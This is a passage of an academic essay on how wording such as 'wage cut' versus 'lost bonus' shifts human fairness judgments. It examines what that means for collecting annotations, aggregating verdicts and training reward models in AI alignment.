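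Even in this role, annotators can be asked about their own view or about other people's. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 online annotators whether it would be unfair to delete one of two similar comments about different social groups and keep the other. They also asked them to guess what the average American would say. Compared with younger people, those aged 38 or over had 15 percent lower odds of accepting unequal treatment themselves, but 27 percent higher odds of thinking the average American would accept it. A developer studying how age affects opinion would get opposite answers from the two questions.

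Annotators play a different role when they have authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the designers even if the designers disagree. A single annotator does not have this authority, but a random or representative group might, if the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Legislators can amend a motion before they vote on it, so annotators with authority should also have some control over the description, or at least be able to reject one they find misleading. Otherwise a developer could get either verdict on the bonus pair by choosing the wording, then say that the public had decided.

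Coyne calls a similar problem "misattribution". It occurs when a company's public account of whose judgments it used doesn't match what it did, and it may make the company seem less responsible for the result than it is.

Coyne advises choosing the annotators' role separately for each kind of question. Evidence suits questions whose answers don't depend on the annotators, and authority or extension suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree. The bonus pair could raise either kind of question. Whether the public objects to the loss of a bonus is a question for evidence, but whether an assistant should tell a worker that the loss was unfair looks more like a decision that somebody needs authority to make.

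### Who writes the question

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which the company used to propose changes to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Participants read prompts that OpenAI had chosen and ranked four AI-written replies to each, rather than commenting on the document itself. When an AI model applied the Model Spec to the same replies, its judgments matched participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time.

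In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants saw six prewritten criteria for a good reply to each prompt and rated them from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. In the fuller of two scoring systems, a criterion's weight was its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people took part per prompt, and the fourth root of 17 is about 2. A prewritten criterion that all of them rated therefore counted about twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating, although people presumably rated their own criteria highly.

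One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants disliked the criterion that the assistant should comply within the law "even when the user's motive is to avoid hiring women". That wording draws every rater's attention to the motive. A criterion such as "explain what employment law permits" could describe much the same reply and might have been rated higher, but the study did not compare alternative wordings.

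The researchers also produced a shorter list for each prompt. A language model, with human review, merged similar criteria, rewrote them all as things to do and kept up to four that were popular and compatible. In the hiring example, the full list includes "Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", while the short list has "Challenge sexist stereotypes". An assistant could satisfy the first, but not the second, by not mentioning stereotypes. The short list also leaves out two criteria from the full list that people liked on average but that conflict, one asking for a clear moral objection and the other for a neutral tone.

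In a follow-up study, people ranked new replies, and the short list matched the crowd's overall order for 76 percent of pairs, about as well as the full list. That suggests the rewriting lost little information about which replies people prefer, but the study did not test whether participants would have endorsed the new wording. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the prewritten criteria may have anchored people's answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

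Other exercises gave the public more control. In 2023, Anthropic let participants submit principles for an AI system and vote on one another's. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) describes a similar exercise that began with about 150 statements from the organizers. Participants added about 1,000 more, and moderators removed another 300, so the organizers still controlled part of the agenda. Stanford had academics and outside groups check the briefing materials for balance for a November 2025 forum of 503 people from the United States and India. Outside reviewers can catch a loaded description, but they would have trouble deciding whether "wage cut" or "lost bonus" is the balanced one.

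### What pluralistic methods still miss

Supporters of pluralistic alignment would reply that developers don't have to combine the verdicts into one. They can train several reward models that represent different views, show users a range of answers, or adapt the system to each user. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split, so a 61–39 division stays visible instead of turning into a unanimous "unfair".

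Disagreement among annotators can be useful if a model captures it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful reply higher for 25 percent of these prompts. A model that used the low end of each reply's range did so for only 13 percent, because the range was wide where annotators had judged by different goals. An assistant could likewise be cautious about calling a pay decision fair when people's verdicts vary widely.

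But these methods can show only the disagreement that the data contain. If every annotator read "wage cut", the system shows a split of 61 to 39 percent, with no sign that another description would have produced 20 to 80. If half the annotators read each version and nobody recorded which, it shows 40.5 to 59.5. A developer may then conclude that the public consists of a strict camp and a lenient one, even though at least 41 percent of people would change their verdict if the wording changed.

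Sorting people by demographic group doesn't solve this. Agis Lerner and colleagues found that a model trained on one group's labels usually predicted that group's fairness judgments no better than models trained on other groups' labels did, although combining the models with equal weight improved predictions. Asking each annotator more questions can help identify types of people, as Halpern and colleagues explain, but someone who thinks the list price is normal and someone who thinks dealers may charge what they like could answer every question the same way.

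Personalization could strengthen a text-reading model's tendency to give the verdict that suits the user's description. A worker and a manager would each get an answer that fits their apparent values, and neither would learn that the other description exists.

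## Which verdict should count when two descriptions disagree?

A developer who decides that "wage cut" and "lost bonus" describe the same outcome still needs a rule for handling the conflicting verdicts. Economists face the same problem, because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose, and that is hard to establish when choices depend on the wording. Their proposed solutions mostly concern people's own purchases and pensions, but we can apply them to fairness by treating "unfair" and "acceptable" as the options a person chooses between.

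### Counting only verdicts that hold under every description

The most cautious rule is to ignore any choice that another description would reverse. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked this rule out in detail. They describe a choice situation by its set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a policymaker should disregard, such as the order in which a form lists the options. If C(X, d) contains the options a person is willing to choose, the person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, when

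y is not in C(X, d) for any admissible (X, d) in which both x and y are available

A person ranks x above y if they never pick y when x is also on offer. Someone who calls both the wage cut and the lost bonus "unfair" therefore ranks "unfair" above "acceptable", and someone who accepts both ranks them the other way. Someone who condemns the cut but accepts the loss of the bonus ranks neither verdict above the other, and this would apply to at least 41 percent of the public.

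Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices can rank only pairs that P* also ranks. But P* may rank very few pairs. Admitting another description can remove rankings but never add any, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices might be useless as a guide if analysts admitted every conceivable situation.

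The result therefore depends on which features count as ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to a planner. If the choice is between a red car and a green one, the colors stay the same whoever decides, so color is a feature of the car. When the person chooses is an ancillary condition, because the timing changes in significance once the planner takes over.

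When applied to pay, this test depends on who calls the money a "bonus". If the employer has always told the staff that it is a bonus, that fact is part of the outcome, because it stays true whoever judges the case, and the two verdicts don't conflict. If only the interviewer or the annotation form uses the word, it is an ancillary condition. In Kahneman and colleagues' story, the workers had been receiving "a 10 percent annual bonus", which sounds more like a fact about their pay than an interviewer's choice of words. On that reading, the cut and the lost bonus are different outcomes under P*, so there is no conflict to resolve.

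The circumstances of a choice may matter too. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to this whole approach because frames affect people's welfare, even though people don't control them when they choose.

An analyst who wants more rankings can exclude some situations, and Bernheim and Rangel favor excluding those in which people misunderstand their options. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described and y after reading part of the description in a dark room. We should trust the first choice. A simple test of knowledge can also reveal misunderstanding. For the inflation pair, a developer could ask annotators whether a 5 percent raise keeps up with 12 percent inflation and drop the verdicts of those who get it wrong. Such a test is harder to devise for the bonus pair, because people can understand both stories perfectly and still react differently to them.

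Two other ways of excluding situations look simpler, but both have problems. The first is to follow the verdict a person gives most often. An analyst can invent any number of variations on a description, so counting them means little, and people may understand an unusual description best. The second is to ask people which of their own verdicts should count. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this is just one more choice. It may conflict with the others, and choices alone can't justify giving it special authority.

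Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar model, in which c(A, f) is the option a person picks from the set A under the frame f. They show that "chosen in every frame" can be a poor guide to what someone wants. In a version of one of their examples, a diner likes salad better than soup but notices the soup first. The diner considers only the soup and orders it when in a hurry, but considers both and orders the salad when there is more time. Neither dish is chosen in every frame, so the rule gives no ranking, even though the diner prefers salad.

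Salant and Rubinstein also warn against treating relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who picks different husbands for different women is not being inconsistent. Neither would a judge be who changes their verdict after learning from the word "bonus" what the employer promised.

A reward model that followed Bernheim and Rangel's rule would abstain when verdicts reverse. The standard model can't, because it has to score every reply, so the developer would have to leave the reversed verdicts out of training or add an output that means "no ranking". An assistant built this way might tell a worker that opinions of the decision depend on whether people see the money as wages or as an extra. That answer is accurate but may be little help to someone deciding whether to complain.

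The designer's moral choice is which descriptions to admit. Most people rank "unfair" first when the only description is "wage cut", but "acceptable" first when it is "lost bonus". Adding a harsher description to these two, such as "the company broke its word to its staff", might leave even fewer people with a ranking than admitting just the two.

We also have less reason to defer to these verdicts than to ordinary choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices should guide policy simply because they are people's choices. This argument is persuasive when people choose their own pensions, but nobody has the same right to decide whether a stranger's pay cut was fair.

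### Counting the consistent judges

To apply P*, we need to know how each person would judge under both descriptions, but most datasets, including the 1986 surveys, record only one verdict per person. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show that one verdict per person can still be enough to learn what consistent judges think, even if we can't tell who they are.

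In their invented example, 40 percent of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. Suppose a default never makes anyone more likely to choose the opposite. Then the 40 percent who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35 percent who opt out would refuse under either. The other 25 percent go along with the default. Of the 75 percent who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53 percent, want to share.

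The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The frame does not change what people actually prefer.
- The frame a person gets has nothing to do with how that person would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

For the fairness pairs, let H be the share of people who say "unfair" after the harsher description, and M the share who say it after the milder one. Then

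share of consistent judges who say "unfair" = M / (M + 1 − H)

In the bonus pair, 20 percent object to the lost bonus, so by the fourth assumption they would also object to the wage cut. Another 39 percent accept the wage cut, so they would also accept the lost bonus. The remaining 41 percent would object to the wage cut but accept the lost bonus. People who judge both descriptions the same way therefore make up 59 percent of the public, and about 34 percent of them (20/59) say "unfair".

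| Pair | Always "unfair" | Always "acceptable" | Follow the description | "Unfair" among consistent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cut / raise below inflation | 22% | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| Surcharge / lost discount | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Wage cut / lost bonus | 20% | 39% | 41% | 34% |

The last column has margins of error of about 8 to 10 points. On these assumptions, most consistent judges accept both wage decisions, while a narrow majority objects to the car dealer.

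These figures differ from a simple average of the results under the two descriptions, which would be 40.5 percent for the bonus pair. Averaging counts the people whose verdict changes with the description as if they were evenly divided, which pulls the result toward 50 percent.

A developer can apply this method to a reward model by keeping only the verdicts that go against the description, which are "unfair" for the lost bonus and "acceptable" for the wage cut. If 100 people judge each description, 20 objections and 39 acceptances remain, and the model learns log-odds of about −0.67 for "unfair". The developer doesn't have to identify which annotators would judge both descriptions the same way, but does have to record which description each annotator read.

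The fourth assumption could fail. Some people might object to the lost bonus but accept the wage cut, because they think a bonus rewards work already done while wages for future work are open to negotiation. If 5 percent of the public think this way, only 15 percent always say "unfair" and 34 percent always say "acceptable", so the share of consistent judges who object falls from 34 to about 31 percent. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people always moves the estimate toward 50 percent. Without the fourth assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 34 percent for the bonus pair and from 59 to 100 percent for the car pair. The majority among consistent judges stays the same in both cases.

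It is harder to draw conclusions about everyone else. Given all four assumptions, the share of the whole public that really considers the act unfair lies between M and H. For the bonus pair, these are the 20 and 61 percent we started with. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 0 and 81 percent. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority could then choose one option under both descriptions even though a majority prefers the other.

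Consistent judges represent the rest only if their consistency is unrelated to their views. Goldin and Reck give two reasons why the two might be related. Traits such as education could affect both consistency and views. People may also think harder when more is at stake for them, so those with strong views are less likely to follow the frame. For example, someone who has lost a bonus they needed for rent may object under any description, while someone who has never had a bonus may go along with the wording. When Goldin and Reck studied enrollment in a company pension plan, they found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enroll.

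One remedy is to make the calculation separately for each group of people with similar traits, then combine the groups in their true proportions. The Verona students who judged the inflation pair are an example. By the formula, 98 percent of the economics students were consistent, and 29 percent of those consistent students objected. For the language students, the figures were 68 percent and 41 percent. If we pool equal numbers of students from the two subjects, 34 percent of the consistent judges object, but economics students are overrepresented among them. Giving the two subjects equal weight raises the figure to 35 percent.

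The adjustment is small here, and it can't correct for differences the developer hasn't measured. That may seriously limit its usefulness with annotators, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

Another remedy is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer, for example by varying time pressure, as Goldin and Reck suggest. Suppose annotators with more time object to the wage cut 55 percent of the time and to the lost bonus 25 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). The consistent group would then grow from 59 to 70 percent of the public, with 5 points of the increase coming from people who always object and 6 from people who always accept. About 45 percent of the newly consistent people would object, compared with 34 percent of those who were consistent from the start. This would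 suggest that people who follow the frame are more critical of employers than the original consistent judges are, but the views of the remaining 30 percent would still be unknown.

The first and third assumptions are moral as well as statistical. As Goldin and Reck acknowledge, people can be consistent and wrong if they make the same mistake under every frame. And if the word "bonus" is morally relevant, the frame changes what a sensible person thinks. Someone who on principle condemns the wage cut and accepts the lost bonus has a stable view, but the method discards both verdicts as effects of wording.

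The designer therefore must decide how to treat the 41 percent who follow the description. Goldin and Reck note that some theorists think inconsistent people have no preference that should count, in which case 34 percent is the final answer. If those people do have views, the designer has to either assume that they resemble the consistent judges or find evidence of what they think.

### Asking what an error-free person would say

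A developer could try to work out what the people who reverse would say if they made no mistakes, instead of setting them aside. Many economists who study welfare take this approach, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman named "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The economist treats inconsistent choices as errors, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those errors, and uses these preferences to judge what is good for the person. In the version by Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a person free of such errors has full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

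Some economists have proposed using a formula to correct for bias. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might have the patient's answers to an earlier survey about medical risks. If the answers conflict, the doctor could fit a model that allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then replace the distorted values with unbiased ones and calculate what the patient would have chosen. A developer could similarly estimate how much extra weight annotators give to losses and remove it.

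For the bonus pair, though, the developer would still need to know which description is neutral, and can't learn that from the verdicts. Infante and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then named a price for selling it back valued it at $7.12. The difference is hard to justify, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

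Infante and colleagues' main objection is that the error-free person may not have a fixed preference either. They imagine Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. But logic and decision theory don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, so these facts may not settle which is better. If they don't, SuperReasoner can choose the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

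If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might have to fill the gap arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues reply that we may have no way to discover this arbitrary preference, and that it would hardly be Joe's. In their view, purification assumes that each of us contains an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, and that human psychology only stops this agent from acting on them. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

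An error-free judge of the bonus pair would be in much the same position as SuperReasoner. The judge would know the company's accounts, the wording of the contracts and what each worker had planned to do with the money, but would still have to decide whether an employer owes its staff what it promised or what it led them to rely on. More information or computing power might not help with that decision.

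Purification works better where there is an objective standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people are making a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. The inflation pair is partly similar, because we can correct anyone who mistook the raise for a gain in real pay. But we would still have to decide which of the two verdicts to change.

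Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification against this critique. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together), and argues that the structural kind can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent. That may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't help much with the bonus pair, because a person who considers the two acts equivalent can make the verdicts fit together by calling both unfair or both acceptable.

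Under this approach, the developer would correct the labels before training the reward model, replacing each annotator's verdict with an estimate of what that person would say without errors. The developer would have to decide what counts as an error, and which verdict to use when correcting it leaves two possibilities. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly object that someone must define "full information" before applying purification, or decide which conditions are "ancillary" before applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule, and that preferences alone don't settle these questions.

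### Agreeing on a standard for the role

All of these methods try to extract a better verdict from the ones people gave. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change with the context, so it is unclear what matching them would mean when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward from preferences is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale. For other tasks, they propose that a system follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards.

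Different systems could then have different standards. A union's advice service could properly emphasize a worker's grievances, while a general-purpose assistant should probably give the worker and the manager the same account of the case. For a system that drafts company announcements, the standard might require every draft to state how much total yearly pay will fall after inflation, whatever the company calls the payment. The reward would then depend on whether the draft includes that figure, so changing "wage cut" to "end of the bonus" would no longer raise the reward on its own.

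It is harder to agree on a standard for judging the decision, but some standards can be ruled out because workers or employers would reject them. If the verdict depended only on whether a payment was called a wage or a bonus, companies could rename part of everyone's pay as a bonus and withdraw it later, so workers would have good reason to refuse that standard. If every lost bonus counted as a wage cut, employers might stop paying bonuses, which neither side wants. The two sides might settle on a rule that a bonus counts as pay once staff have received it for three years, unless the employer said at the start that it could end. Surveys can't produce a compromise like this, though they can show that people disagree about lost bonuses.

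Framing could still influence the negotiation. People may approve of a rule that "employers may withdraw discretionary payments" and reject one that "employers may cut pay that staff depend on", even if both rules cover the same cases. Unlike respondents in a telephone survey, negotiators have opponents who will point out the other description. But the stronger side may still get the wording it wants, and the company that pays for an assistant usually has more influence over it than the staff affected by its advice.

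Writing down the agreed standard creates a further problem, because the AI system has to interpret the wording. Edelman and colleagues criticize developers for storing values as plain text without explaining what values are or how they relate to each other. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A rule against "endorsing unfair pay cuts" would likewise leave the model to decide whether ending a bonus is a pay cut, and its answer might depend on how the change is described.

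Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind a value and its links to other values. For example, an annotator might object to a wage cut because families had planned around the money. That objection would also apply to cutting a bonus that arrived every year, but an objection based on the employer breaking a contract might not. A reward model that learned the annotator's reason could evaluate the bonus cut without another human verdict. Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

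With role-based standards, the reward model scores replies by whether they meet the standard instead of by how many annotators would choose them. The designer still has to decide what role the system plays, who the stakeholders are, and what the system should do if they can't agree. If negotiations over the regular bonus fail, the assistant could explain the disagreement without taking a side, much as it would under Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

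## Can annotators be asked in a way that reduces the problem?

Before collecting verdicts, a developer can try to prevent the conflict instead of deciding afterwards which verdicts to follow. The interviewers in the 1980s read each person one description and asked for one verdict. Annotators can see both descriptions, learn more about the case, train beforehand and answer more than once. All of these changes can affect people's answers, but it is much harder to show that they make the answers better.

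### Showing both descriptions to the same person

The simplest change is to show each annotator both the wage cut and the lost bonus. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, while in separate evaluation each person judges only one case. Annotators who think the two descriptions fit the same act then have a chance to notice and resolve any conflict between their judgments.

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) compares people's judgments of two well-known moral problems when they consider them separately and when they consider them together. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people who judge the problems separately approve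 of acting in the first and disapprove in the second, although acting kills one person and saves five in both. When participants considered the problems together, their judgments followed a principle that rejects action in both.

Joint evaluation therefore made people more consistent, but it did so by making them less willing to approve of diverting the trolley. Utilitarians would say this made their judgments worse, because they gave up the right answer to match the wrong one. People who think it matters whether a death is intended or a side effect would also object, because participants abandoned a sound distinction. In later studies, Barak-Corren and colleagues made participants choose between two harmful actions, and they preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repellent. What people conclude from a comparison can therefore also depend on the question they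 are asked afterward.

The results of *Dirty work, clean hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) are easier to welcome. Participants were more lenient toward people who caused harm through someone else when the evaluation was separate, but not when it was joint. Few people would defend the idea that an employer is less to blame for a pay cut if a consultant carried it out.

In both studies, comparison removed a distinction between similar cases, whether or not the distinction was worth keeping. (Comparison can also create a distinction, as when people who compared two sellers of $150 tables noticed a difference that separate groups had not reacted to.) So annotators who see both stories may give the wage cut and the lost bonus the same verdict even if the stories deserve different ones. But the developer would still learn whether people whose answers depend on the description would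 settle on "unfair" or "acceptable" if they had to reconcile those answers, which the 1986 surveys could not show.

People who see both versions might also settle on one answer only to look consistent, since they can guess what the researchers expect, as Charness and Levine pointed out. Annotators may have a further reason to adjust their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape an AI system. However, the pressure to look consistent doesn't always work. Many of McCaffery and Baron's participants contradicted themselves even though they saw the same taxes described both as bonuses and as surcharges.

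A later question could help separate the two explanations. If an annotator compares the stories and decides that a regular bonus is part of people's pay, then a month later they should object when a company ends a yearly holiday payment, even without a wage cut to compare it with. Someone who only wanted to look consistent would have no reason to object. The developer should also vary which description comes first. If people who start with the wage cut end up calling both acts unfair, and people who start with the bonus end up accepting both, joint evaluation has made each person consistent without removing the framing effect.

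### Explaining the consequences

Another approach is to tell annotators more about an act's consequences. In the largest relevant experiment, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022, *Is the Price Right?*) surveyed 7,612 people in Canada and the United States in spring 2021 about price surges. Each respondent read two versions of a story in which demand for a product suddenly rises. In one, the company raises the price to five times its old level. In the other, the government stops it from doing so. Respondents rated how fair each version was, then chose the one they would prefer in their own country.

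Some respondents also read about the consequences. In the story about a drug, the price goes from $200 to $1,000 and only 30 percent of patients get the drug in the first year. The high price attracts competitors, so a year later a treatment costs $300 and 80 percent of patients get one. If the government caps the price at $200, no competitor appears and 50 percent of patients get the drug each year. In the story about hand sanitizer, the company ships extra stock to the region with a shortage only if it can charge the higher price.

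| Product | Chose the price surge, consequences not described | Chose the price surge, consequences described |
|---|---|---|
| Medical drug | 11.4% | 33.4% |
| Home treadmill | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Hand sanitizer | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| Hand moisturizer | 22.4% | 46.1% |
| All four | 20.7% | 43.5% |

By comparison, mentioning that the company's own costs had risen added only 4.7 points. Mentioning a pandemic made no detectable difference.

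About a third of the respondents returned in December, and this time all of them read the consequences. Among those who had not read them in May, support for the surge rose from about 20 to about 40 percent. The researchers compared each person's two answers and estimated the effect at 17 points, a little below the 23-point difference between separate groups. This shows that individuals change their answers when they learn about the trade-off. Because everyone had just read the explanation, the study can't show whether its effect lasts for months.

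The separate fairness ratings help explain the change. Describing the consequences made the surge seem 0.39 standard deviations fairer to customers, and the government's price cap 0.81 standard deviations less fair to them. A single question about fairness would not have shown this, or that respondents on average rated the surge as unfair to customers (−4.39 on a scale from −10 to 10) but mildly fair to the company (1.76).

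However, the researchers invented the consequences. In every story, letting the price rise eventually supplies more people than capping it does. Elias and colleagues chose these outcomes because they are typical of the public debate, and they acknowledge that others are possible. They could have described the consequences just as clearly with no competitor entering the market, so that 30 percent of patients got the drug each year at the high price and 50 percent under the cap. That version would probably have reduced support for the surge.

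The researchers reply that hardly any respondents mentioned the figures when they explained their choices, so the figures probably mattered less than the general idea of a trade-off. But someone who doesn't mention a figure may still have been persuaded by it that more patients will get the drug, which is a claim about the outcome.

Extra information is a correction for a framing effect if it is true, fits both descriptions equally well and settles something people would otherwise have to guess from the wording. Total pay before and after the change meets this test. What the company told its staff about the payment also meets it, if people had been inferring a promise from "wage" or the lack of one from "bonus". If the developer adds only that the company would otherwise have laid off two people, this may be true, but it favors the company under either description. Including it but leaving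 out what the staff had planned to do with the money would create a new frame.

A developer can check which of these has happened by giving the same facts to readers of both descriptions. If the 41-point gap shrinks, the facts have probably replaced guesses people were making from the wording. If disapproval falls by 20 points under both descriptions, people have changed their minds about the act, but the framing effect is as large as before. Elias and colleagues did not vary the description of the price increase, so their experiment can't show whether information about consequences would reduce a framing effect.

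Giving people more information also has limits. Even when shown the consequences, 56.5 percent of respondents preferred the price cap. Most of them had read that the cap would leave more customers without the product, so not knowing about this effect can't fully explain their preference. The published abstract of *Is the Price Right?* concludes that a significant divide remains between standard economic thinking and the public's "nonutilitarian values".

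### Training annotators and changing the question

Developers usually give annotators instructions, but could also teach them how to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short routes and said which route in each pair they preferred.

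The researchers wanted people's choices to follow a formula that a learning algorithm could assume. One formula, partial return, adds up the points earned during the clip. Another, regret, measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible. The two formulas can favor different driving. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may earn more points during the clip than one that heads straight to its destination, yet have higher regret.

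Displaying the relevant number next to each route moved people's choices toward either formula. This only shows what is possible, since a developer who already knew the correct number would not need annotators. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked for both formulas, with ten people in each group. But several results were less encouraging:

- When people learned to use partial return, their choices fitted that formula better, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from them than from untrained people's choices.
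- When people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game about a spaceship, the partial-return training carried over but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired people out.
- Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly toward partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect.
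- In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to produce one pattern of choices had a significant effect only in the direction of another.

Rewording the question takes little effort, but these results suggest that a developer can't predict the effect without testing it. Each group also had only nine or ten people, so the experiments could easily have missed modest effects.

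Fairness judgments pose a deeper problem for this approach because there is no known score to check them against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change only how people expressed their values, not the values themselves, and they could check the result because the game has a known scoring system. Suppose a developer teaches annotators to compare each worker's total pay with last year's and to call any avoidable drop unfair. Most would then probably condemn both the wage cut and the lost bonus, closing the gap between how people judge the two. If the developer taught them instead that only a broken promise is unfair, most might accept the loss of the bonus whatever the company called it. In either case, the annotators would agree with each other and with their training, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about what they think is fair.

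Training is still appropriate if annotators are extending the designers' judgment, one of the roles Coyne describes, and the developer doesn't present the results as public opinion.

### Repeated and reworded test items

A developer can test annotators' answers before using them, instead of changing how people judge. Ghafouri and colleagues propose building four checks into a dataset. Annotators see some items again in a later session, see others reworded, and see pairs of replies in the opposite order. They also judge several items that involve the same value, such as privacy, to test whether their position on it is coherent.

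For rewording, an annotator's score is the share of equivalent pairs that the annotator judges the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, "the same" can mean within 15 points. What happens to an answer then depends on why it seems to have changed:

| What the answers look like | Likely explanation | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large swings on something like a greeting | No real opinion | Exclude or give less weight |
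| Different answers to equivalent wordings | Preference constructed on the spot | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| High ratings for an obvious failure | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Stable answers in all the checks | Genuine preference | Keep, including disagreements between people |

The checks can also produce a single reliability score for each annotator, and training can multiply the penalty from that person's answers by the score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to calculate it, which can give different results. For example, an annotator might score 0.95 for repeated items, 0.55 for reworded ones, 0.90 for order and 0.80 for related items. Averaging these gives the annotator's answers a weight of 0.80, while using the lowest score gives them a weight of 0.55.

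These checks are good at finding people who give random answers, but they are riskier for the bonus pair. If the developer has listed the pair as equivalent, an annotator who believes on principle that companies owe their staff wages but not bonuses gets a low score for reworded items and looks like someone who made up an opinion on the spot. The proposal to review or drop items on which too few annotators are consistent has a similar problem. At most 59 percent of the public would judge the bonus pair consistently, so a cutoff of, say, 70 percent would flag it. A developer who automatically dropped flagged items would then lose the kind of case that needs attention.

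A developer can avoid this by scoring annotators only on pairs whose equivalence nobody disputes, such as "$5 off a $20 ticket" and "a $20 ticket for $15". Disputed pairs can stay in the dataset as questions about fairness, without counting against anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues say testing everything would be expensive and suggest starting with a small set of repeated items. They also note that consistency checks can't detect when two annotators mean different things by a word like "helpful", since each may use it the same way every time. Annotators could also differ in this way over what "unfair" means.

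### Penalizing different scores for equivalent texts

The last method leaves the annotators alone and changes the reward model. When Wu and colleagues retrained a reward model on paraphrases, they added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong predictions:

penalty = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The constant α, set to 10 here, controls how much consistency matters compared with accuracy. The reward model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to typing errors and other changes that were not in its training data. An AI judge preferred chatbot replies selected with this model to those selected with a standard reward model in up to 59 percent of comparisons. But accuracy on the original, unaltered test fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent for ordinary chat and from 84.6 to 78.9 percent for safety questions.

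A more recent version comes from robotics, where *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task from 1 to 5. One model gave the same video a 1 or a 5 depending on whether the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" or "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The researchers collected 2,390 videos with more than 21,000 paraphrased instructions and counted how often a model scored the same video as both a failure and a success. With the most heavily reworded instructions, some general-purpose models did this for more than half of the videos. Larger models were not reliably better.

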